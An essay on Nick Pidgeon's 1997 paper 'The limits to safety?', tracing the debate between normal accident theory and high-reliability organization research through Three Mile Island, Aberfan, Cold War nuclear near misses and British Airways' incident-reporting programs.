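# Nick Pidgeon's "The Limits to Safety?" and the debate over normal accidents and high-reliability organizations

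## What Pidgeon asked in 1997, and the theories he was weighing

In *The limits to safety?* (1997), the psychologist Nick Pidgeon asks whether organizations that run hazardous technology can learn to avoid disasters. The paper is part of a debate that began in the 1980s among social scientists who study systems such as nuclear plants, air traffic control and aircraft carriers. Normal accident theorists, who follow the American sociologist Charles Perrow, hold that some technologies will eventually produce a serious accident however well people run them. High-reliability researchers study organizations that have run dangerous technology for long periods with very few serious failures, and try to find out what those organizations do right. Pidgeon came to the debate from older British research on how disasters develop, which the sociologist Barry Turner began in the 1970s. The debate now bears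 on AI laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable AI models.

Pidgeon trained in mathematics and psychology and began studying the causes of major accidents in the 1980s. He told Heyman and Brown (2012), in *Perspectives on the ‘lens of risk’ interview series*, that David Blockley, an engineer at Bristol, and Turner, then at Exeter, shaped his thinking in that period. They were all asking what it means for a "socio-technical system" to fail. Silbey, in a critical review of writing on safety culture, quotes Pidgeon's 1991 account of that term, which stresses how closely a large technology depends on the people, groups and organizations that operate it. Pidgeon later moved into research on how the public perceives risk, partly because that was where the funding was. But in 1997, the year of the paper, he brought out a new edition of Turner's main book, *Man-Made Disasters* (Turner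 and Pidgeon, 1997), first published in 1978.

### Turner's stages

Turner worked from the reports of official inquiries. He began with three disasters, then analyzed 84 accident reports that the British government had published over eleven years (Choo, 2008, *Organizational disasters*). He concluded that disasters follow a common course, which he divided into six stages.

1. People in an organization or industry share beliefs about the world and its hazards, and they write those beliefs into laws, codes and working procedures.
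2. During an incubation period, events that do not fit the beliefs pile up. Nobody notices them, or people notice and misread them. This can go on for years.
3. A precipitating event, or trigger, draws attention to some of the hidden problems and changes how people see the period before it.
4. The disaster itself begins. Equipment fails and people may die, and the old beliefs collapse as well.
5. Rescue and salvage follow, with whatever quick rethinking the emergency demands.
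6. After an inquiry, people revise their beliefs and rules to fit what they have learned.

Unlike an engineer's fault analysis, the scheme considers people's beliefs at nearly every stage. Whether a leaking valve counts as a warning depends on what the people around it think can go wrong, and a fault can remain in plain view for a long time if they all share an understanding of the plant that makes the fault seem harmless. The long accumulation in stage two therefore requires a shared mistake as well as defective parts.

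Choo lists four ways in which Turner thought this happens. People start from wrong assumptions. They cannot handle all the information in a complicated situation. They let rule violations pass because the rules are ambiguous or because they are unsure what to do. And they are reluctant to fear the worst. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), an early paper on three disasters, Turner also found that organizations neglected complaints from outsiders and that "decoy" problems drew attention away from the real danger. Often somebody did know the crucial fact. Tombs (1990) quotes Turner's summary that the information does not reach people with the power to act, at the right time and in a form they can use.

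The last stage is the weakest part of the model. Turner wrote at length about how disasters build up but much less about what happens afterwards, and he more or less assumed that people would learn. Pidgeon conceded in the 1997 edition that the original model implicitly assumed that readjustment "can and will take place". Much of his own paper is about why it may not.

### Perrow and Three Mile Island

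Perrow built his theory on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. Two years later, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, he argued that nobody could have prevented it. His argument depends on the details of the accident, which Ohio University's *Book Review Normal Accidents* sets out in order.

Water in this kind of reactor runs in two separate loops. The primary loop carries heat out of the core, and the secondary loop uses that heat to make steam for the turbine. The accident started when the secondary loop's pumps stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from a seal in the purifying equipment and set off a false signal. Emergency pumps came on, but they were pushing against valves that workers had left closed after maintenance two days before. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have shown the valves were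 closed. Automatic controls then shut down the chain reaction, but a reactor core keeps giving off heat after a shutdown. With nowhere for the heat to go, the pressure rose until a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed again once the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that it was closed, because the light showed only that the controls had sent the command to close it.

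Those four failures took thirteen seconds. Over the next 140 minutes some 32,000 gallons of coolant, about a third of the total, escaped through the open valve.

High-pressure pumps had now started to force cold water into the reactor, and the operators cut them back, the decision for which the President's Commission on the accident would blame them. They had no gauge for the water level in the core. They could see that the pressurizer, a tank whose cushion of steam protects the pipes from shocks, was filling up, and standard procedure was to prevent that. Perrow stresses that some of the manufacturer's own experts also feared a full pressurizer. The operators had to choose before anyone could know that cutting back was wrong. The core overheated and was seriously damaged, and 33 hours into the accident hydrogen exploded inside the containment building with about half the pressure the building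 was designed to withstand.

Perrow drew two concepts from this, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. At Three Mile Island, a chain of events linked a wet seal in the purifying equipment to a relief valve on the other loop, though the two had no obvious connection, producing readings that made no sense to the people in the control room. A system is tightly coupled if one failure quickly causes others, leaving little time or slack to step in. The steam generators in this design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty in other firms' designs. In the 1981 article Perrow still used the two ideas almost interchangeably. His 1984 book, *Normal Accidents*, separated them, as the theory requires.

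Choo uses a large university to show why. Its staff and students affect one another in many unexpected ways, so it is complex, but a strike or boycott rarely shuts it down, because the university can reschedule classes. An assembly line is the opposite case. One jammed station stops all the others within seconds, but the failure follows a known route, so an engineer can install a cut-out in the right place beforehand. Perrow's kind of accident requires both complexity and rapid spread, so that people do not understand what is happening and have no time to work it out.

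Perrow called the result a normal accident, meaning one that the structure of a system makes inevitable sooner or later, even if it is rare. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he wrote in the book. He also thought that the usual remedy of adding safety devices could make matters worse, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest. He did not see better management as an easy solution either. Unforeseen interactions require operators on the spot to act on their own judgment, while tight coupling requires central control, and he doubted that one organization could provide both.

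Perrow and Turner disagree about warnings. In September 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had cut back the injection pumps in the same way. They avoided a serious accident because the plant was running at nine percent of capacity. Engineers at Babcock and Wilcox, the manufacturer, saw the danger and proposed warning every plant with this equipment. Their memo passed between departments for months, until a manager told a colleague at the water cooler that it was okay, no problem, and left him wondering what that meant. The episode seems to fit Turner's idea of an incubation period, but Perrow thought such examples were mostly a product of hindsight. American utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and people could tell which ones mattered only after an accident.

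Perrow is persuasive about the 2,000 reports but less so about Davis-Besse. That near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not) involved the same valve and the same mistake as the later accident, and the company's own engineers had understood it. The company sent out their memo quickly after the accident. But Perrow has a further reply, which is that people who heed a warning may still not know what to do. The new instructions proved dangerous when operators at another plant followed them a few months later, and the experts changed them back to something close to the old ones.

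### The high-reliability reply

Research on high-reliability organizations (HROs) began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, names herself, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin as the founders; Karl Weick, an organizational theorist, soon joined them. An HRO is an organization that runs hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious failures. The group's examples included air traffic control and aircraft carriers. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, calls this research an "optimistic rejoinder" to Perrow and lists what the researchers believed these organizations had in common: technical expertise, stable processes, a high priority on safety, attention to problems and a disposition to learn. Front-line workers could also improvise, and even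 get round a foolish rule in a crisis. If that is right, some organizations have learned to cope with the conflict Perrow described between central control and local judgment.

Pidgeon was considering the earlier Berkeley work, because the best-known statement of the high-reliability position came two years after his paper. In that later work, *Organizing for High Reliability*, Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999) moved the emphasis from the conditions under which reliable organizations work to what their members do from moment to moment. They called this collective mindfulness and said it consists of five habits.

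Preoccupation with failure comes first on their list. People assume that their current work already contains undetected errors, an attitude that Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work* calls chronic worry and describes as hard to keep up. Reluctance to simplify interpretations means that they distrust the first familiar explanation and keep looking for the cause. Sensitivity to operations means that they stay aware of what is actually happening at the working level and manage changes to it carefully. Commitment to resilience includes continual spending on training and corrective action, according to MRO's *Five Principles of High Reliability Organizations* (2022). Under deference to expertise, whoever knows most about a problem makes the decision, whatever their rank.

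The operators at Three Mile Island seem to have lacked these habits when they noticed a sharp spike in reactor pressure and blamed a faulty instrument. The second habit should prevent that kind of simplification, but instruments were failing that morning, and Perrow did not think the guess unreasonable. Operators could not run a power station if they treated every odd reading as the start of a disaster.

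Leveson and her colleagues raise a more damaging objection to both camps. Air traffic control, they point out, is safe largely because engineers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time. Aircraft carriers in peacetime also have slack, because crews can delay or divert planes. The good records of these organizations therefore do not show that good habits can overcome the structure that worried Perrow, since that structure was largely absent. Perrow, meanwhile, put aircraft and nuclear weapons in his most dangerous category, although airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident. He also admitted in a footnote that he might have judged an industry's complexity and coupling partly from how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

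Each side can therefore fit the other's evidence into its own theory. Normal accident theorists can cite a plane crash, and HRO researchers can cite the long decline in plane crashes. Readers can interpret Scott Sagan's archival study of near misses with nuclear weapons as evidence of either luck or sound defenses.

### Pidgeon's questions and his answer

Pidgeon asked three questions that bear on both sides of this argument. The first is what culture contributes to an institution's vulnerability or resilience to disaster. The second is what culture can do to make safety and learning possible. The third is whether a theory of why institutions are vulnerable can guide practical efforts to make them resilient.

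Turner and the HRO researchers each offer part of an explanation for why organizations are vulnerable or resilient. In Turner's account, shared beliefs blind people during the incubation period, while the Berkeley group credits shared habits with keeping them alert. Safety culture, the shared beliefs and practices that determine what an organization treats as dangerous and how it responds, can evidently make an organization more vulnerable or more resilient. An organization cannot do without one, because people who work together need some common idea of what to worry about. Silbey complains that people who invoke safety culture often borrow the word "culture" from sociology and anthropology without the theory that goes with it.

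Pidgeon was more doubtful than Turner had been about organizational learning, which is lasting change in what an organization believes and does, made in response to incidents and errors. Pidgeon and O'Leary (2000) set out the obstacles to it more fully in *Man-made disasters*. They observe that people who try to specify a safe culture commonly assume effective learning, when real organizations can strongly resist the full lessons of their own mistakes. One barrier they name is difficulty with information, of the kind Turner had described. The other is blame and organizational politics.

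The 1997 paper emphasizes politics. Critics who doubted that organizations could be made safe had focused on the political processes that corrupt learning, and Pidgeon agreed that these were a real obstacle. He concluded that such problems, above all blame, "ultimately require political solutions". He took his examples from aviation safety monitoring systems.

The reasoning seems to be that the person who knows most about an error is often the person who made it. If that person expects punishment, it is sensible to keep quiet, and the problem goes on incubating. The people who hand out the blame also have interests of their own. Perrow's account of Three Mile Island shows how this works, although he used it for a different purpose. Babcock and Wilcox told the press that one valve had failed and that the operators had then failed to follow correct procedures. Perrow noted that an owner or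 manufacturer has good reason to prefer that version, because admitting a fault in the whole system would mean admitting liability. Operators get no credit when they break a procedure and it works, and an inquiry that stops at their mistakes leaves the design unchanged. Appeals for more openness will not change any of this while the same people keep the same power to punish. That requires new rules about who may use a report of an error, and against whom, and changing those rules is a political act even inside a single company.

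Pidgeon therefore differs somewhat from both camps. Perrow thought the structure of certain technologies limited safety, and he proposed giving some of them up. Pidgeon wrote about a limit that comes at least partly from how people distribute power and blame, which they can change without giving up the technology. HRO researchers also believed that people could improve their organizations, but mostly by changing attitudes and working habits. If Pidgeon is right, habits such as preoccupation with failure will not last long in an organization where people lose their careers for reporting failures.

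His position does not answer all of Perrow's case. An organization could abolish blame and still meet a combination of faults that nobody had imagined and so nobody could have reported. Blame also explains less of Three Mile Island than one might expect. The engineers who wrote the Davis-Besse memo do not seem to have been afraid of anyone. Their warning stalled because the manager who received it had other work that seemed more urgent, which is an example of difficulty with information.

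### His later view of Perrow

Pidgeon returned to Perrow after the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. In the interview with Heyman and Brown that October, he treated Perrow and Turner as allies. He thought both had seen that some systems contain "deep forms of ignorance", a phrase he explained with a scale. At one end is the chance that a pedestrian will die on the streets of Cardiff in the coming year, which anyone can work out from past records. Further along are events that may happen only once, where an expert can still state a degree of belief. At the far end, where Perrow's accidents belong, nobody knows the probabilities, the consequences, or even what should go into the model. Pidgeon thought Fukushima showed that the people who model high-risk systems would have to think harder about such "blind spots". He said that Perrow's book explained the event far better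 than Ulrich Beck's *Risk Society*, which most sociologists of risk had read.

Pidgeon did not go as far as Perrow (2011), who repeated in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* that same autumn that some complex systems are "just too dangerous to exist", regardless of regulation or staff training. Pidgeon described the German government's response to Fukushima as very precautionary and the British and American response as a decision to learn from the accident and carry on with nuclear power, but he did not say which he preferred.

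Some later writers on Fukushima nonetheless set Pidgeon against Perrow, citing him for the claim that people can prevent disasters in complex, tightly coupled systems by building high-reliability organizations. That claim is much more confident than the abstract of his 1997 paper, which reports attempts to describe the safe organization and then turns to the politics that get in their way. It is also hard to reconcile with the interview. Pidgeon thinks some accidents lie beyond what anyone could envisage, so he is unlikely to believe that five good habits will always prevent them.

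## What accident inquiries, archives and fieldwork show

These theorists disagree partly because they studied different material. Turner read official reports on disasters. Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, searched military archives for disasters that nearly happened. The Berkeley researchers watched organizations at work on days when little went wrong.

### Inquiries

Turner drew on 84 reports, but he built the theory on three accidents he studied closely. SINTEF's *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a Norwegian review of accident theories, lists these as the 1966 landslide at Aberfan in Wales, a 1968 collision between a train and a huge road transporter at the Hixon level crossing, and the 1973 fire at Summerland, a leisure complex on the Isle of Man. In all three, several groups in separate organizations were each dealing with part of one large safety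 problem.

On October 21, 1966, a heap of colliery waste at Aberfan slid down the mountainside onto a primary school and nearby houses, killing 144 people, 116 of them children. A tribunal under Lord Justice Edmund Davies heard 136 witnesses over 76 days and traced the causes back almost thirty years. In 1939 a waste tip a few miles down the valley slid, and an engineer wrote a memorandum on how water makes tips unstable. One of the older tips at Aberfan slid in 1944. The National Coal Board, the state company that ran the mines, nevertheless started a new tip there in 1958, over springs that appeared on published maps. That tip slid in 1963 but didn't reach the village.

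In 1963 an engineer at the local council wrote about the danger from waste behind the school, but the council's letters focused on the fine, wet waste that the colliery had begun adding to the tip. The Board later stopped adding it, which eased the worry but left the tip where it was. The wet waste was a decoy problem in Turner's sense. The Board had detailed rules for safety underground, where miners expected deaths, but no policy on the stability of tips. On the last morning the crew found that the top of the tip had sunk by about ten feet, and they arranged to stop tipping but did not think of the school.

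Turner's explanation fits this case well. He thought that one person's mistake could rarely cause a disaster in a place people believed to be safe, because the mistake also needs time and the resources of a large organization. One man with a wheelbarrow could not have moved enough material to bury a school. The example also shows how much a public inquiry can find out, since a tribunal can compel testimony and compare files that the organizations involved had never compared with each other.

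The obvious difficulty with inquiries is hindsight. The retrospective *Barry Turner* quotes Turner's advice not to judge decision-makers "too harshly in the light of the knowledge that hindsight gives us". Inquiries also make problems look clearer than they were. Before a disaster, people face a vague problem that may be nobody's responsibility. Afterwards they read about a specific hazard, such as the unstable tip on top of a spring at Aberfan. Perrow credited Turner with this observation and considered the added clarity a barrier to learning. The objection applies less to Aberfan, though, because the same tip had slid three years earlier.

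Another of Perrow's objections is harder to answer. He called accident investigations "left censored", meaning that they examine systems that failed but not similar systems that didn't. Suppose 900 of 1,000 collieries ignore complaints about their tips, and ten tips slide, nine of them at collieries that ignored complaints. An investigator who reads the ten reports will find neglect in 90 percent of them. But slides occurred at 1 percent of both the neglectful and the careful collieries, so in this example neglect made no difference. Turner's reports cannot rule that out. They show that disasters can build up in the way he described, and have done so repeatedly, but not how often organizations with the same faults escape disaster.

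### Archives

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan chose to study an organization with an excellent public safety record, the American nuclear forces. According to SINTEF, the Defense Department put the risk of an accidental nuclear attack at virtually zero. Sagan regarded this case as a "tough test" for Perrow, because if the troubles Perrow predicted turned up even here, they would probably turn up elsewhere. He also treated the high-reliability position fairly. In a passage quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019), he describes it as the plausible belief that a well-designed organization can make up for the known weaknesses of the people in it.

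Sagan looked especially closely at the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Around midnight on October 25, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a black bear. The base sounded its sabotage alarm, which set off alarms at other bases in the region. Racket's *The Duluth, Minnesota, Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*, drawing on Sagan's book, recounts that a wiring mistake at Volk Field in Wisconsin set off the alarm for nuclear war instead. Pilots there climbed into interceptors armed with nuclear weapons meant to explode in the air against incoming bombers. According to NTI's *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII*, a commander who had realized the error drove onto the runway to stop a plane from taking off.

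Each interceptor carried one man, and Sagan told Racket that the pilot's determination and training were the only safeguards against the weapon's use. The incident also illustrates Perrow's point about safety devices, because the alarm network meant to protect the bases carried a false warning from one to another.

Sagan found several serious incidents of this kind, but his more original claim was about how the military responded to them. Commanders were officially committed to avoiding mistakes, but people lower down repeatedly made decisions that favored readiness for war. Strict discipline, which some HRO researchers credited with making military units reliable, could also "encourage excessive loyalty and secrecy", and in some cases people covered up safety problems to protect the institution's reputation. Anyone who exposed a serious failure had a lot to lose. Sagan concluded that an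 organization's interests can prevent it from learning even from plenty of incidents. Pidgeon took a similar position four years later.

The same secrecy limits Sagan's evidence. If people hid failures from their superiors, an unknown number of those failures never reached an archive. Other records were still classified when Sagan wrote. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that he covered the false missile warnings of June 1980 without documents that the government has since released. Defense Secretary Harold Brown, who dealt with those warnings, held something like both theories at once. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, he told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would keep them under control.

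Sagan's study may also have been a weak test of the HRO researchers' claims. He showed that the nuclear forces had dangerous incidents, but the researchers had never said that such organizations have none. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen made this point in 1994, adding that Perrow had never told anyone to do without backup systems. Archival evidence would count against the Berkeley group only if it showed that good organization made no difference to how the incidents ended.

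### The exchange of 1994

The *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published an exchange on Sagan's book in 1994. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, credits Sagan with starting the debate in its familiar form, because he was the first to present the two bodies of work as rivals and call one optimistic and the other pessimistic.

La Porte denied that the two approaches were rivals. His best argument was that the Berkeley project followed on from Perrow's work, since someone can accept that complex, tightly coupled systems are prone to accidents and still ask why a few of them have far fewer than expected. Perrow disagreed. He suspected the researchers of "going native", meaning that they had spent so long with the people they studied that they came to see the organization as its members did. He had a point, because an observer who needs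 a commander's permission to come aboard will have trouble finding what the commander wants to hide.

Sagan called for a political theory of reliability. HRO researchers listed learning from accidents among the habits of a good organization, and he thought they also had to explain why people with careers and budgets to protect would want to learn.

Rochlin's most useful argument was his 1993 warning that "high reliability" sounds like a fixed standard that an organization has met, when the group meant to describe how people manage a demanding technology from day to day. He would have preferred "reliability-seeking". A near miss at a nuclear base does not refute that description. Unfortunately, an actual accident might not either, because an organization can keep seeking reliability after failing to achieve it.

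The exchange did not settle much. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, says that the field's debates stalled very early and have persisted without much progress. On the conflict between central and local control, for instance, HRO researchers answer that leaders can set the premises of decisions centrally and leave the decisions to people on the spot. That may be right, but showing that it works when something truly unexpected happens would take evidence from the sites.

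### Fieldwork

The Berkeley group chose its sites because they were successful. It began with the federal air traffic control system, Pacific Gas and Electric's power operations in California, and two Navy aircraft carriers, the *Enterprise* and the *Carl Vinson*. It also studied the power company's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The researchers decided beforehand which organizations qualified as highly reliable, and Bourrier stresses that they never meant to test this on a large sample. La Porte had been a Marine Corps pilot, and according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, he got the team places aboard the carriers.

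Roberts recalls that questionnaires and formal interviews were of little value at first because the researchers did not know enough to ask the right questions, so they watched people work. They saw an ordinary hierarchy in routine work, but in emergencies and at busy times whoever knew most made the decisions. On the aircraft carriers, even the lowest-ranking sailor could call off a landing. At least three people, overseen by a senior officer, controlled the setting of the arresting gear, the cables that stop a plane on deck. Crew members watched each other work and had twenty different communication devices, from radios to telephones powered by the speaker's voice.

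Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts observed that the Navy ran its carriers well with young and mostly inexperienced sailors, even though it replaced half the officers on a ship every year and had to rebuild the working organization from scratch about every eighteen months. Electric utilities and air traffic control, by contrast, relied on long training and stable teams. The carriers' record therefore casts doubt on the assumption that reliability comes from accumulated experience, and Perrow's theory does not obviously explain it.

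Fieldwork can avoid the problem of hindsight by recording what people do before anyone knows the outcome. It is much weaker at showing whether those practices cause the good record. Roberts admits that the researchers knew little about the sites' histories, and she tells a story, probably apocryphal, about an army gun crew in which one man always stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody could say why until a First World War veteran explained that he was holding the horses. A visitor might have listed this among the crew's practices without realizing that it no longer served a purpose.

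The Navy's improvement over time is ambiguous in the same way. According to Navy figures reported by Flight Safety Australia, 776 naval aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. Better habits may explain some of the decline, but the Navy also introduced angled flight decks, steam catapults and mirror landing systems over the decades, and the totals are not adjusted for how many planes it was flying.

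The researchers also studied only parts of larger organizations. For example, Roberts's group studied the electricity business of Pacific Gas and Electric, whose gas pipeline at San Bruno, California, later exploded. Roberts herself lists the explosion among recent failures of reliability. It does not contradict her group's findings about the electricity business, but a good safety culture there evidently did not protect the whole company.

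### Leveson's test

Leveson and colleagues examined both theories from an engineering standpoint. They point out that studying organizations chosen for their good safety records cannot show that the habits found there caused those records. Perrow raises the reverse objection to accident inquiries, which leave out the organizations that did not fail. Roberts accepts Leveson and colleagues' criticism and says that most research in the field still chooses organizations this way. SINTEF defends the case studies, arguing that there is no other feasible way to study a complicated organization in depth.

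Comparing similar organizations is a partial remedy. Bourrier compared four nuclear power plants, including Diablo Canyon, and found that workers at some plants often departed informally from the rules while those at others rarely did. She attributes the difference to how each plant organized its work. Her comparison is useful evidence that organization affects behavior, but four plants are too few to show an effect on serious accidents.

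Leveson and her colleagues criticize Perrow just as strongly. They say he used "coupling" loosely, whereas engineers distinguish coupling in time, control, data and physical structure. He also gave whole industries a single rating. He classed space missions as tightly coupled, although spacecraft designers deliberately use loosely coupled designs. He ranked manufacturing among the safest kinds of system, although it includes oil refineries and chemical plants, which have many accidents. His impression of nuclear power may have come from the United States, where the authorities had historically required one basic design. If engineers can choose how tightly to couple a plant, Perrow's argument applies to particular designs, and an industry can have both good and bad ones.

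Their most important criticism is that both camps tended to treat reliability as the same thing as safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, whereas a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander although, on their account, every part of it was reliable. When the spacecraft extended its legs during the descent, the movement produced a brief, normal signal. The software engineers had been told that such a signal would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines, and the lander fell and was destroyed. The designers had failed to consider how the legs, software and engines would interact.

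A second computer running the same software would have made the same mistake, so backups don't help against this kind of accident. Backups do help when parts fail independently, as parts mostly did at the Berkeley sites. An alert crew might not help either. A junior sailor can safely call off a carrier landing because the plane flies on into nearly empty air. At busy airports, some pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to planes taking off from a crossing runway. A person on the spot can make that decision well only if they have information about the whole airport, or if someone has already arranged the traffic so that the two paths cannot meet.

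The Berkeley findings may not apply elsewhere. Leveson and colleagues identify three conditions at the sites that most organizations lack.

- **Nearly full technical knowledge.** La Porte and his co-author Paula Consolini wrote in 1991 that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Most people who run hazardous technology do not, and Perrow's accidents happen in the part they do not understand.
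- **Stable processes.** Air traffic control had worked in essentially the same way for thirty years, and carriers had changed slowly over about seventy-five. People had time to learn from experience before the technology changed. A company that competes by innovating cannot wait that long.
- **Little conflict between safety and other goals.** Air traffic control exists to keep planes apart. The researchers saw the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather at little cost. In contrast, before the *Columbia* accident NASA gave its shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline for the space station.

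HRO researchers have some answers to this. Rochlin's criteria, which Roberts reprints, require an organization to maintain a high level of service as well as safety, and the public will notice at once if either slips. Air traffic controllers cannot ground every plane, so they do face a conflict between the two, though perhaps a milder one than a manufacturer with a deadline. The changing crews on the carriers also show that stable technology can coexist with very unstable staffing. The founders were more modest than their followers about applying the findings elsewhere. Bourrier says that they meant the term for a small group of organizations from which society demands operation without failure, that they never counted NASA as one, and that they did not set out to give recommendations. On that reading, they would accept much of the criticism, which applies more to the consultants and hospitals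 that later adopted the label.

Sagan's work raises the question of what happens when these conditions disappear. He studied a military organization in a crisis, when readiness for war competed with safety, and found the secrecy and distorted learning that the Berkeley group had mostly not seen in peacetime. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove that pressure explains their different findings, but that seems more likely than one group of researchers simply being wrong.

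### Why a near miss counts for both sides

Perrow would say that a bear, a faulty alarm circuit and an international crisis combined that night at Volk Field in a way nobody had foreseen. A high-reliability researcher could reply that an officer noticed the mistake and acted on his own judgment in time. Both descriptions are accurate, but the two sides disagree about whether the pilots or their controllers would have caught the error if the officer had been slower.

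The good record does not settle this. Suppose that there have been twenty near misses as serious as this one, and that each had a one in ten chance of ending in a nuclear explosion. The chance of getting through all twenty would be about 12 percent, which is lucky but hardly incredible. If the risk was one in a hundred each time, the chance would be about 82 percent. Having had no explosion favors the lower figure, but only by a factor of about seven, and someone who started out strongly convinced of the higher one could reasonably still believe it. (A risk of one in two is another matter, since the chance of surviving twenty of those is about one in a million.)

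Records of more near misses would narrow the range, provided they were consistent and noted which defenses failed and which held. Sagan had to reconstruct the near misses he studied from records the military had kept and released. A better count depends on the people involved being willing to report their own mistakes while they still remember them.

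## Incident reporting at British Airways, and the problem of blame

With Mike O'Leary, a captain in British Airways' safety department, Pidgeon studied how the airline collected reports of this kind. They named two barriers to learning: difficulties with information and the politics of blame. The two need different remedies. Staff may report everything they see and still leave investigators unable to tell which reports matter, or they may be afraid to report even when investigators are keen to act on warnings.

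### Information and safety imagination

Carl Macrae, whose doctoral work Pidgeon and O'Leary supervised, spent about 400 hours with the safety investigators of a large British airline. *Interrogating the Unknown* (Macrae, 2007) describes how a team of four or five may receive 9,000 reports a year, or about 40 a week for each investigator. Most reports are a line or two long. Typically, something went wrong, somebody fixed it, and the person reporting saw only part of what happened. The investigators cannot follow up every case, which is the difficulty Perrow saw with reports from American nuclear plants.

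Pidgeon and O'Leary's answer was "safety imagination", a set of habits for thinking past the familiar explanation. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide from a European association of safety specialists, lists their guidelines. People should fear the worst, ask "what if" about possible hazards, and mention every worst case. They should run meetings to draw out different views, and suspend assumptions about how people did the job in the past. They should also tolerate ambiguity, because a new hazard is never clear at first, and force themselves to picture a near miss turning into an accident.

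At Davis-Besse this would have meant asking what the stuck valve could do at full power. The manufacturer's engineers more or less did ask that, but their warning stalled, so imagining a catastrophe is not much use unless the warning reaches someone who can act. It also takes time, and an investigator with 40 new reports a week cannot do it for each of them. Macrae found that investigators selectively looked for reports that cast doubt on something the airline thought it knew, such as those that fit a pattern with earlier incidents or clashed with what the investigators expected.

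### How fear removes the reports

None of this helps if people don't file reports. The psychologist James Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, lists several reasons they may not: the extra work, doubt that managers will do anything, the wish to forget the event and, above all, fear of reprisals. He quotes O'Leary and Sheryl Chappell of NASA, who warned that disciplining one reporter could stop useful reports from everyone else. Managers may then mistake the lack of reports for a sign of safety. ESReDA adds that some companies make this worse by paying bonuses for periods without incidents.

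Denmark offers some evidence that fear of blame can keep many incidents from being reported. According to GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from an international aviation network, Danish air traffic controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year. In the early 2000s Denmark changed its law to protect controllers who reported, and in the first year they filed 980. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Danish airspace is unlikely to have become three times as dangerous in a year, so controllers had probably not been reporting most of these events. The new law also made it an offense not to report, and the air traffic service briefed its controllers at length, so the increase cannot be attributed to the protection alone.

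The change began when the chairman of the controllers' association went on prime-time television to describe the obstacles to reporting, and a parliamentary committee took up the matter. Pidgeon's view that blame needs a political solution was literally true in this case.

### The three British Airways programs

British Airways made its changes inside the company. O'Leary, Macrae and Pidgeon described them in a paper for a Glasgow workshop. Johnson (2002) edited the proceedings, *Workshop on the Investigation and Reporting of Incidents and Accidents (IRIA 2002)*. The airline ran three programs at the same time, each with different rules about who learned what.

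The oldest part of the airline's safety database holds air safety reports. Pilots must file one after any event that could affect safety, and managers can see who filed it. In return, under a standing instruction signed by the chief executive, the airline does not normally discipline anyone over an incident they have reported. It makes an exception for an employee who acted recklessly, or whose failure to act was out of keeping with their training and responsibilities. An employee who discovers a safety incident and does not report it faces full disciplinary action.

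Suppose a pilot descends to the wrong altitude and corrects the mistake before anyone complains, and the airline has a one in ten chance of discovering it on its own. If the airline punishes every such error it learns of, reporting makes punishment certain, so the pilot does better to keep quiet. Under the standing instruction, an honest report does the pilot very little harm, while concealment is penalized if discovered, so the pilot does better to report even though the chance of discovery is the same.

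Pilots still have to trust the airline, because the instruction lets the company judge whether someone was reckless. Unsurprisingly, pilots wrote these reports carefully. O'Leary, Macrae and Pidgeon observe that they gave factual accounts of what happened but very rarely mentioned, for instance, losing track of what the aircraft was doing.

The airline therefore added confidential human-factors reports in 1992. When a pilot's ordinary report seems to involve human factors, the safety department sends each crew member a voluntary questionnaire about why the event happened and how they coped. Specially trained pilots run the program from the safety department, outside the chain of command for flying, and they do not enter names in the database. They report the issues to managers separately from the incidents, so that nobody can work out who was involved. They can also telephone the pilot to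 clear up anything ambiguous, which would be impossible if the reports were anonymous.

These replies cover only about a tenth of the ordinary reports, but they contain things that pilots would not tell a manager under their own names. In one study the analysts compared older aircraft with newer ones that had computer screens in the cockpit, noting each instance in which a crew's awareness of the situation had helped or harmed. In the older aircraft 79 percent of these instances were positive, against 60 percent in the newer ones, although people had expected the new cockpits to improve awareness. The comparison is rough because it uses only 396 instances from about 3,700 reports, nearly all of them written after something had gone wrong, and because most of the older fleets also carried a flight engineer. But the airline had already noticed that serious ground-proximity warnings were more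 common in the newer aircraft, and it now had a possible explanation.

Flight-data monitoring detects events whether or not anyone reports them. Software scans the recordings from each flight for departures from the normal range, such as an altitude error of more than 400 feet. Technical managers and representatives of the pilots' union discuss the results every month. If an event looks serious, the union representative talks to the crew and brings back their explanation without telling the managers who they are. Both the union and the airline had misgivings at first, but O'Leary and his co-authors say that the agreement had lasted thirty years without a breakdown.

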